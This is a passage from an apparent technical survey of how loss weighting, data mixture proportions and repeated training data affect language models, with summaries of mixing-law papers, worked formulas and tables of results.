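These limits matter when a rare group contradicts a pattern that holds for the rest of the data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using two sets of images. In the first, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men, and the models were trained to recognize blond hair. The researchers weighted the loss so that each group, such as waterbirds on land or blond men, counted equally, and measured the error on whichever group did worst.

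On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. Training a large network on only 3.4% of the photographs, with equal numbers from each group and no weighting, brought the worst-group error down to 15.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much the model must memorize. A large network can classify birds mainly by background and memorize the few that appear against an unusual one. If it relied on the bird itself, which is harder to recognize, it would have to memorize the unclear pictures in every group. Using the background therefore takes less memorizing when the exceptions are rare, and Sagawa and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution of a simplified linear model favors this shortcut. Upweighting the exceptions doesn't change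 how many the model has to memorize, but dropping common examples reduces how much it would have to memorize to rely on the bird.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested balancing on these two image sets and on two text tasks, using a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, for the text. The method it calls reweighting is upsampling, because it changes how often training draws each example. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the four tasks. The models in the last column were trained to the end with very little regularization.

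| Training data | With tuned stopping and regularization | Without early stopping, with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Small groups upsampled | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Large groups cut to the size of the smallest | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Upsampling did almost as well as dropping data when it was carefully tuned, but without that tuning most of the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts for duplicates. Early stopping may have made upsampling a way of dropping data, since the best upsampled run on CelebA stopped after seeing only 44% of the distinct photographs in the majority. Dropping data can also hurt performance. When Idrissi and colleagues dropped data to balance the classes but not the groups within them, the average fell to 69.6%, possibly because few examples of the rarest groups remained.

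Weights can do better than dropping when the model is too small to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the retraining of only a network's last layer, where examples often outnumber the parameters being trained. If a fraction π of the examples belongs to the rare class and there are δ parameters per example, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors in their model is

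$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The formula's first term is the usual correction, which is 9 for a class with 10% of the data. With ten examples per parameter, the formula gives a weight of 17. With five or fewer, no weight is large enough to equalize the errors. Where the formula applies, weighting works better than dropping examples, which leaves fewer of them for the same number of parameters. These results assume squared loss and classes with bell-shaped distributions, but in tests on real photographs, the best weight also rose as data became scarcer.

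Normal training may also end long before the limit in the proofs. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layers of image networks and BERT and found that convergence to the max-margin solution was extremely slow. They also found that AFR, a method that upweights examples the original model handles badly, helped the worst-performing group mainly because its weights implicitly balanced the groups.

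### One prompt with two answers

Language models differ from these classifiers because the same words can have several correct continuations. Suppose a prompt appears many times in the training data, with answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If the model gives B a probability of q and each B has a weight of w, the average loss is

$$-0.7\log(1-q) - 0.3\,w\log q$$

The weighted loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of q = 0.3w/(0.7 + 0.3w), where w is B's weight. Without extra weight, the best prediction is 30% B. Tripling B's weight raises it to 56%, as does drawing B three times as often, and a weight of 10 raises it to 81%. Training longer does not undo the change, because the examples conflict and no model can give both answers a probability of one.

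The solution can also be written as

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} + \log w$$

Here log w is added to a fixed number, −0.85, whereas in the margin calculation it was added to a margin that keeps growing. If every copy of the prompt had answer B, the best prediction would be 100% B at any weight, and extra weight would only make the model approach that prediction sooner.

Vo shows both outcomes on one set of points, arranged in two interlocking crescents. A linear model can't separate the crescents, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. A small neural network could separate them, and its final predictions didn't depend on the weights.

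Next-token prediction contains both situations at once. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes a model that learns only its last layer. Under certain conditions on the data, the odds between tokens that follow a given context in training come to match their relative frequencies. Tokens that never follow it become ever less likely, and a margin determines the direction in which the parameters grow. After "She is excellent at her role as a", extra weight on "doctor" should therefore permanently raise its odds against "lawyer". The exclusion of "run", which never follows this context, does not depend on the weights in the long term.

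Pretraining mostly resembles the case with conflict, although a large enough model could in principle memorize each long passage, since long passages seldom recur word for word. Models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and they have to make similar predictions for similar passages. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) provides direct evidence that weights can leave a large trace at this stage. In its runs, extra weight on mathematics nearly doubled the GSM8K score.

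SFT comes closer to the conditions under which the effect of weights fades. The datasets are small, most prompts have a single response, and training may pass over the data several times. But several passes may be far too few. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task that normally takes three or four epochs. With the most extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilize. A typical SFT run probably stops while its weights still matter, so the same weight could have less effect in a longer run.

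For the developer with 100 corrections, the effect of extra weight depends largely on what the 900 ordinary dialogues contain. If the assistant lets false statements pass in some of them, those dialogues conflict with the corrections, and extra weight can have a lasting effect on how often the model objects. If no user in the ordinary dialogues says anything false, the model can fit both them and the corrections completely. Extra weight then mainly speeds up learning, and any effect on unfamiliar prompts may fade with further training. Adding corrections on other subjects could still change how the model responds to unfamiliar prompts.

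## How well can the effect of a data mixture be predicted?

Small experiments can often predict a larger model's loss on a given kind of text to within a few percent, even for untried mixtures. This helps a developer choose how much of each kind of text to use in pretraining. The predictions are a much weaker guide to behavior, because they cover only loss or, at most, scores on tests of ability.

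In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues describe choosing a mixture as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture, and the outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the lowest loss on held-out text. Solving both directly would require a full training run for every candidate mixture. A data mixing law avoids most of those runs by using a fitted formula to predict loss from each source's share of the mixture.

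### Fitting a formula to small runs

A developer trains small models on a range of mixtures, measures their losses on held-out text, and fits a formula to the results. The developer then uses the formula to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss and trains a large model on it.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use this formula:

$$L_i(r_1,\dots,r_M) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{M} t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

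L_i is the loss on held-out text from source i, M is the number of sources, and r_j is the share of source j in the training data. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i sets the size of the rest. More of source j lowers the loss on source i if t_ij is negative and raises it if t_ij is positive. The formula holds for one model size and one number of training tokens.

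Ye and colleagues arrived at the exponential by training models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from the losses, the logarithm of the remainder formed a straight line when plotted against the share. They rejected a power law, the usual form for such curves, because it goes to infinity as a share approaches zero, while a model that has never trained on code can still predict some of it from what it has learned from other text.

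An invented example with two sources, code and web text, shows how the formula can be used to choose a mixture. Let r be the share of code, and suppose the small runs gave a loss of 1.5 + exp(−8r) on code and 2 + exp(−4(1 − r)) on web text.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.42 | 2.02 | 2.22 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 2.02 | 2.10 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 2.03 | 1.99 |
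| 20% | 1.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| 39% | 1.54 | 2.09 | 1.82 |
| 60% | 1.51 | 2.20 | 1.86 |

Raising the share of code from 1% to 5% lowers the loss on code by 0.25, and raising it from 10% to 20% lowers it by the same amount. If the developer cares equally about both losses, the best share is the one at which a small increase in code lowers the code loss as much as it raises the other loss. Setting 8·exp(−8r) equal to 4·exp(−4(1 − r)) gives r = (4 + log 2)/12, or 39%. If the code loss had 10% of the weight, the best share would be 21%. The best training mixture can therefore differ from the mixture of text the developer wants the model to handle.

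### How far the exponential law reaches

Ye and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and predicting the losses on eight others. The average errors were 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text. Each is between 4% and 8% of the error from always guessing the middle of the observed range.

In a separate fit to five broad groups of text from the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, most pairs of groups hardly affected each other. Among the exceptions, dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and symbolic material (code and mathematics) raised the loss on prose. A developer who increases one source may therefore have to check for damage in a seemingly unrelated one.

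Predicting the losses of a large model takes two more fits. Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they used one power law to extrapolate the losses to 100 billion tokens and another to extrapolate them to a model with 1 billion parameters. They then fitted the mixing law to these predictions, so an error at any stage could carry over into the final mixture.

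The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture matched the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the training steps. By the end, its loss was as low as the default mixture would have reached with 48% more steps. The 48% is an estimate from the fitted curve, because nobody ran the longer training.

The law also helped predict how much new material a trained model can take before it gets worse at what it already does, a problem closer to behavior shaping. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model on four mixtures of Python code and its original training data. From those runs, they correctly predicted the share of Python that would leave the loss on the original data unchanged.

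### Weights from one model, shares for another

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) finds a mixture without fitting a formula. It first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model of the same size, called the proxy, on batches that draw equally from every source. At each step, it compares the two models' losses and gives a higher loss weight to the sources on which the proxy lags furthest behind the reference. It then averages the weights over the run and uses them as sampling shares for a large model. The equivalence between loss weights and sampling shares on a full dataset would allow this conversion.

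With 280-million-parameter models, this procedure took 8% of the computation needed to train the final 8-billion-parameter model. It raised the share of one large web source in the Pile from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the Pile's default mixture, and loss was lower on all 22 sources, including those with reduced shares. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples from very predictable sources and has little left to learn from very unpredictable ones, while training on the sources in between improves its predictions on the others.

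Xie and colleagues also compared the proxy with a model of the same size trained on data sampled in proportion to the learned weights. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy had an average loss of 2.02, the resampled model 1.83, and a model trained on the default mixture 1.87. They suspect that the difference between weighting and resampling explains the gap between the proxy and the resampled model. The comparison does not isolate that difference, though, because the proxy's weights kept changing during training while the resampled model's shares were fixed.

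A larger proxy did not always lead to a better mixture. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 1.64 with the default mixture, 1.40 with the mixture from the 280-million-parameter proxy, and 1.54 with the mixture from the 1-billion-parameter proxy, which favored a different web source. DoReMi also doesn't estimate the loss that a mixture will produce, so the developer must train on the mixture to learn how good it is.

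For *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 Pile sources, using 1 billion tokens per model. Training all 512 took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. They fitted a set of decision trees to predict the loss on web text from each source's share of the mixture. The trees can evaluate a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds, and the final mixture is the average of the 100 with the lowest predicted loss.

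To check the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on mixtures not used to fit the trees. The correlation between the models' predicted and actual ranks was 97% for the trees, compared with 88% for a linear formula. The models' scores on a test of completing everyday descriptions ranged from 33.0% to 43.4%, depending on the mixture.

RegMix assumes rank invariance, meaning that the better of two mixtures for a small model is also better for a large one. The 97% figure supports this for loss on web text, but Ye and colleagues cite studies in which the ranking changes with model size and the number of tokens, so they extrapolate each mixture's loss separately before comparing them.

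Methods without an explicit formula still make assumptions about how loss depends on the shares. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) expressed several methods as versions of one optimization problem, each with its own implied mixing law. The paper found that the methods set the parameters of these laws inaccurately, which explained their inconsistent results. Its own method, also called Aioli, therefore repeatedly estimates the parameters and adjusts the shares during training.

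With most of these methods, adding a new source can mean starting over. *Chameleon* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) avoids this by computing each source's share from how similar the sources' representations are in a small trained model. Finding a mixture for a 684-million-parameter model took 0.8 hours of processor time, compared with 7.4 hours for DoReMi. The method gives more weight to sources that have much in common with the others for pretraining, and to distinctive sources for fine-tuning. A developer cannot predict a mixture's loss from similarity alone.

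### Putting model size into the formula

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put model size, training length and the mixture into a single formula. With N parameters and D training tokens, the simpler of their two laws is

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_{i} C_i\, r_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term depends only on the shares r_i, the third only on the size of the model, and the fourth only on the amount of training. The other letters are constants fitted to the small runs, with a separate set for each kind of text whose loss the developer wants to predict. Because the terms are added together, the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the second law, called the joint law, A and B also depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

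Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven sources. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual loss.

| Held-out text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
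| Common Crawl (web text) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| arXiv | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources, but its large error on Wikipedia gave the joint law the lower average error, 1.30% against 1.39%. An error of 4.45% could easily exceed the difference between two sensible mixtures.

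Together, the fitting runs used about four times as much computation as the single 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to inform, although that run was short by current standards. Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough for a good fit with up to eight sources, far fewer than the 160 combinations of mixture and model size in their main experiment.

The law also assumes an endless supply of new text from every source, so its predictions can be wrong for small sources that training has to repeat. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem by accounting for repetition explicitly. Another assumption is that the shares stay fixed throughout training, so the law doesn't apply to schedules that put mathematics last.

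### Sources compete for capacity

The formulas of Ye and Shukor fit the data but don't explain why one source's share affects the loss on another. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives an explanation from a simplified model of learning, in which each source is a list of skills ranging from very common to very rare. All sources share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has rare skills of its own. A model of limited size can't learn everything, so it learns the skills that reduce its total training loss the most. When the share of code goes up, learning rare coding skills reduces the total loss more, so the model learns them in place of rare skills from other sources.

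Competition for capacity cannot be the full explanation, because it implies that the best training mixture always equals the target mixture. Dai and Zheng therefore add a second effect. Even a skill that the model has room for stays imprecise until the model has seen enough examples of it, and some sources need more examples than others. The best mixture gives these harder sources more than their target share. The loss on source i then becomes

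$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D r_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here x_i is the amount of capacity source i gets when the sources compete for it, and it depends on all the shares. D·r_i is the number of training examples from source i, and the other letters are constants.

Dai and Zheng compared their formula with four earlier methods, using the 64 models with 1 billion parameters that Liu and colleagues had trained. They fitted each method to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others on 17 sources. One of the four methods was BiMix. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes BiMix as a method in which the loss on a source depends only on that source's share of the mixture and the length of training.

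| Method | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, both effects | 1.53% | 0.034 |
| Dai and Zheng, capacity only | 2.06% | 0.051 |
| Additive law (Shukor and colleagues) | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| BiMix | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| RegMix | 6.48% | 0.136 |
| Exponential law (Ye and colleagues) | 6.99% | 0.059 |

The exponential law ranks last on relative error but is close to the additive law on absolute error. Its largest misses were probably on sources with low losses, where a small absolute error is a large relative error. BiMix ranks better on relative error than on absolute error. RegMix was at a disadvantage because it had fewer than 64 runs to learn from, instead of its usual 512. With 17 sources, the new formula has 85 constants to fit, compared with 323 for the exponential law and 595 for the additive law.

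Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, use the same idea of competition and test it on a much larger model. In one experiment, they kept the mixture fixed and compared small, medium and large models. Going from small to large improved the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For general-knowledge text, the ratio was 4.3. This suggests that extra capacity does not go to all sources in equal proportion, so the best mixture should change with model size. They predict that larger models need more knowledge text and less code and mathematics.

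Their models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models they used for fitting had up to 7 billion parameters in total and 150 million in use per token, while the target model had 55 billion in total and 1.2 billion in use. On a weighted average of seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the target model scored 53.2% with their data mixture, 52.6% with one from Shukor and colleagues' law and 49.6% with one designed by hand. The lead over the older law is small, and Shukor and colleagues' mixture did better on both mathematics tests, including GSM8K, where it scored 70.5% against 69.3%.

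### Shares that teach nothing

All of these laws describe smooth curves, on which even a small share of a source has some benefit. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a case in which a small share has almost no benefit. They mixed web text with generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. After training, they prompted the model with the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the fact correctly.

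A model with 70 million parameters trained on 320,000 biographies had near-zero accuracy when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data. Its accuracy climbed steadily only once their share exceeded 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The thresholds also appeared in the validation loss, so they did not come from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

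Gu and colleagues found that training longer barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after they extended training to 512 billion tokens, which meant training on each biography about 3,000 times. At 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

Their explanation also relies on limited capacity. A model minimizes its training loss by using its capacity where it reduces the loss most. If each biography is rare, memorizing one lowers the average loss less than a slight improvement on web text does, so the model uses no capacity on biographies. Once their share is high enough, memorizing them becomes the better use of capacity, and the model learns many of them. Under this theory, only a source's share of the objective matters. Increasing a source's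 loss weight should therefore also push it over the threshold, though these experiments changed only the data.

The theory also predicts where the threshold lies. If the loss on web text falls with model size as a power law with exponent α, the lowest share at which a model of capacity M learns the facts is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where p is how often each fact appears within its own source. For α, Gu and colleagues measured 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. When they measured the threshold directly, the exponent was 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 times as rare.

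Because p is in the formula, removing data can increase what a model learns. Training the 410-million-parameter model on a random 56% of the biographies raised its accuracy on the full set from near zero to 39.8%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. When 62.5% were kept instead, accuracy was still near zero. In another experiment, on real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the key facts multiplied the number of facts learned by up to 20 without changing the source's total share.

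The curve for a whole source can be smooth even if single facts have thresholds. In Dai and Zheng's simpler model, each skill is either learned or not, and the loss is smooth because it adds up a huge number of skills with different thresholds. Facts in the biographies cross their thresholds together because the biographies are so uniform. Gu and colleagues expect sharp jumps to be harder to see in varied sources such as Wikipedia, even if individual facts still have thresholds.

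A small model may learn nothing from a source that would benefit a large one, so a developer who experiments on small models could wrongly drop that source. The developer could also make the opposite error by fitting a smooth curve only to shares above the threshold where the source starts to help. The curve can predict a benefit from a share that is too small to have any.

### From predicted loss to behavior

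None of the laws above was fitted to how often a model refuses requests, writes toxic text or flatters its user. The closest they come to predicting behavior is predicting test scores. Li, Gu and Zhang fit a second formula that converts losses on more than 200 held-out datasets into accuracy on 14 standard tests, with low error on all of them. Those tests measure what a model can do, but a model that can name the capital of Australia may still agree with a user who thinks it is Sydney.

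The choice of held-out text also matters. Shukor and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the seven sources, and another on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset used for alignment. The first scored 32% on MMLU and the second 37%, while a model trained on the sources in their natural proportions scored 25%, about the same as guessing. A developer who wants a particular behavior could similarly choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on held-out examples of that behavior, such as corrections.

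That loss may still be a poor measure of the behavior. Suppose a held-out correction has 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, and the first token of the reply decides whether the assistant objects or goes along. If the probability of objecting rises from 10% to 90%, the loss on that token falls by log 9, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.011, or 0.7%. The additive law's error was larger than that on four of the seven sources in Shukor and colleagues' test, so a law with typical accuracy could miss this change in behavior. The average loss could also fall by the same amount because the model had only learned the style of the corrections.

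The developer could avoid this dilution by fitting the curve directly to the log-odds of objecting, measured at several shares of corrections. Some measurements should use false statements about subjects missing from the training data, and some should come from shares close to the planned one, in case the behavior has a threshold. Even then, a law fitted to pretraining runs may not hold for fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogues, where the model starts with most of the relevant knowledge and may see every example several times.

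## What does repeating data do?

A small source soon runs out of new text, so raising its share means repeating it. The first few passes are usually worth almost as much as new text. Later passes add less, and eventually they make the model worse at predicting new text, even new text from the repeated source. How soon that happens depends on the model's size, the length of training and the rest of the mixture.

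Counted in tokens, the number of passes over a source is

$$r = \frac{h\,D}{U}$$

where D is the number of tokens in the whole run, h is the source's share and U is the number of distinct tokens in the source. Suppose a run has 10 billion tokens and gives a 20% share to a source of 117 million. The source has to fill 2 billion tokens, so the model passes over it about 17 times.

A loss weight could give the source the same influence in a single pass. The source would then supply 1.2% of the tokens, and a weight of 17 would bring it to 20% of the total. The weighted run would have room for 9.9 billion tokens of other text instead of 8 billion, but its gradients would usually be noisier.

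Repetition also makes short trial runs a less reliable guide to the full run. A trial of one-sixteenth the length has 625 million tokens, and a 20% share of that is 125 million, or about one pass through the data. The trial therefore tests the 20% share when nearly all of its text is new to the model, while the full run will show the model the same text 17 times.

### Matching the passes in a trial run

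In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) correct for this by shrinking the source along with the run. If the trial uses only a sixteenth of the source (7.3 million tokens), a 20% share again means 17 passes.

Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. Each model trained on web text, which never repeated, mixed with a small, cleaner source. The small source was either WikiText (117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles) or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The full runs had about 3.8 billion tokens, and the trials were a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter and a half as long. At each length, they varied the small source's share in steps of five percentage points until they found the share with the lowest loss on held-out text from that source.

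The table shows the best share of WikiText in the full run and the share the shortest trial suggested. The passes and tokens per parameter are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter, full run | Best share, full run | Passes at that share | Trial without matching | Trial with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 125 | 75% | 24 | 100% | 20% |
| 124 million | 30 | 35% | 11 | 100% | 15% |
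| 345 million | 11 | 20% | 6 | 95% | 10% |
| 757 million | 5 | 15% | 5 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.17 billion | 3 | 15% | 5 | 100% | 5% |

For the largest model, the trial missed the best WikiText share by 0.85 without matching and by 0.10 with it. With PubMed, the errors were 0.70 and 0.15. Matching removes most of the error, but an error of 0.10 is still large when the best share is 0.15. A developer who followed the matched trial would use a third of the best share of WikiText, and in the full runs even a share of 0.10 was significantly worse than 0.15.

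Matching made the prediction worse for the 30-million-parameter model. That model does best with 24 passes over WikiText, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sixteenth of the source leaves it too little distinct text to learn from.

Matching also loses its advantage when the developer can run trials of several lengths. The developer can then fit a straight line to the unmatched results to see how the best number of passes changes as the run grows. At 1.17 billion parameters, unmatched trials gave an error of 0.09 with two lengths, 0.05 with three, and 0.01 with four. The matched errors were 0.22 and 0.11. The benefit of matching is therefore that it needs fewer trials. For each mixture tested, one trial length takes 6% of the full run's tokens, two take 19%, and four take 94%.

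When the mixture included both WikiText and PubMed, one matched trial was not enough to find the best share of web text. For the 757-million-parameter model, a single trial gave an estimate of 85% when 65% was best, and adding a second trial length corrected this. The 124-million-parameter model needed four lengths to come close to its best loss. Each configuration was run only once, and "best" refers to predicting Wikipedia or PubMed text, not to any test of ability or behavior.

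### How many passes are useful?

A common rule of thumb allows about four passes. It comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and always repeated the whole dataset. A model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They summarized their results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

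$$U_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The fitted value of R* was about 15. At that value, four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and the total never exceeds 16 times, however many passes are made.

An extra pass over the data can make a model worse, which this formula does not allow for, and two papers from 2026 measure when that happens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated tokens as new ones but adds a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to (r − 1)N/U, where N is the number of parameters, so it grows with the model and shrinks as the source gets larger. The paper also tests a fuller version of the law against the older formula by using each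 to choose a model size and number of passes. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the older formula led to a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one led to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had the lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 17.7 against 19.3.

Lovelace and colleagues also found that the penalty shrinks with stronger weight decay, which reduces the size of the parameters slightly at every training step. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual strength cut the penalty by about 70%. A developer who has to repeat a source can therefore avoid some of the penalty without changing the data.

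Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. They then calculated the number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

This comes to roughly five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. At a given ratio of tokens to parameters, model size hardly matters. But when the amount of distinct text is fixed, a larger model has less of it per parameter and should make fewer passes over it. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion.

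These results suggest another explanation for the drop from 24 passes to five in Zhou and colleagues' table. They attribute it to model size, but every model trained on the same number of tokens, so tokens per parameter also fell from 125 to three. The results may also explain why every matched trial pointed to too little WikiText. A trial one-sixteenth as long has one-sixteenth as many tokens per parameter, so the same number of passes does more harm in the trial than in the full run.

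If that is right, a developer should shrink the model as well as the data, as Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*. They mixed web text with a second source (code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text), repeated only the second source, and kept tokens per parameter constant. The best number of passes over the second source hardly depended on how much distinct text it contained, but rose slightly with model size. A number that is safe for a small model is therefore probably safe for a larger one.

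A source can usually be repeated more often when it is only part of the mixture. In more than 2,000 training runs, most at about 100 tokens per parameter, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that the best number of passes over a scarce source reached 15 to 20. The paper's explanation is that new text from the other source keeps the model from overfitting. On that basis, 17 passes would be reasonable for a small model trained for a long time but too many for a large one trained briefly.

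A developer can also avoid some repetition by accepting slightly worse text. The same paper compared a strict filter, which kept the best 1% of web documents, with a looser one that kept roughly the best 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on the target text was 2.33 with the looser filter and 2.80 with the strict one.

The evidence conflicts on which kinds of text tolerate the most repetition. Chai and Xiong trained a small model on one source at a time and found that repetition did more damage with predictable text, such as code, than with books. Li and colleagues found that sources with a lower final loss, which are also more predictable, did best with more passes. The correlation between final loss and the best number of passes was −0.94, but across only four kinds of text. The two studies also measured predictability differently, and only Li and colleagues mixed in web text.

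The spacing of the repeats matters too. Chai and Xiong trained some models by going through a whole dataset repeatedly, and others on the same text by repeating each portion several times in a row before moving on. Repeating in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while shuffling the portions within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. A developer who shows each of 100 corrections three times should therefore spread the copies across training.

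### A small subset can damage the whole model

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text in general. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new and 10% came from a small repeated subset. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its loss on new text rose to about that of a model half its size.

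The damage was greatest when the subset was repeated an intermediate number of times. A large subset repeated a few times is almost like new data, and a tiny one repeated thousands of times takes little capacity to memorize. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the worst subsets are small enough for the model to memorize but large enough to use up much of its capacity.

Repetition harmed some abilities far more than the average loss showed. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, models did only as well on general text as models up to 15% smaller. On a test of copying a paragraph that had already appeared several times in the prompt, some did only as well as models a third of their size. Copying from the prompt works on text the model has never seen, so the decline in this ability suggests a shift from general methods toward memorization.

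Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which left the large models undertrained by later standards. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths proportional to model size and still found a peak in the damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the most damaging number of repeats was somewhere above 100, and that run did no better than one without repetition that used two-thirds of the computation. For a model a tenth that size, the peak was at about 1,400 repeats. The loss rose by only 1% to 4%, but at this stage of training even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computation.

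In both studies, the repeated subset was ordinary text with no special value. A developer who repeats a source on purpose may accept some general damage in exchange for what the model learns from that source, but has to measure both the damage and the learning.

### Memorizing the wording

A model is also more likely to reproduce text word for word when that text is repeated in its training data. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for studying memorization, tested this by inserting one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data. The models began to favor the inserted version after as few as four copies.

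Removing exact duplicates reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) cites earlier evidence that near-duplicates, such as copies with small edits, account for most of what models memorize. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an earlier finding that models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having seen that exact passage in training.

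Changing the objective may keep a model from reproducing repeated text where removing copies does not. *Apertus* (2025) trained a pair of open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and inserted passages from books into their pretraining data up to 128 times. The models did not reproduce the passages. The paper attributes this to excluding selected tokens from the loss, which keeps the model from learning a long passage as an unbroken sequence.

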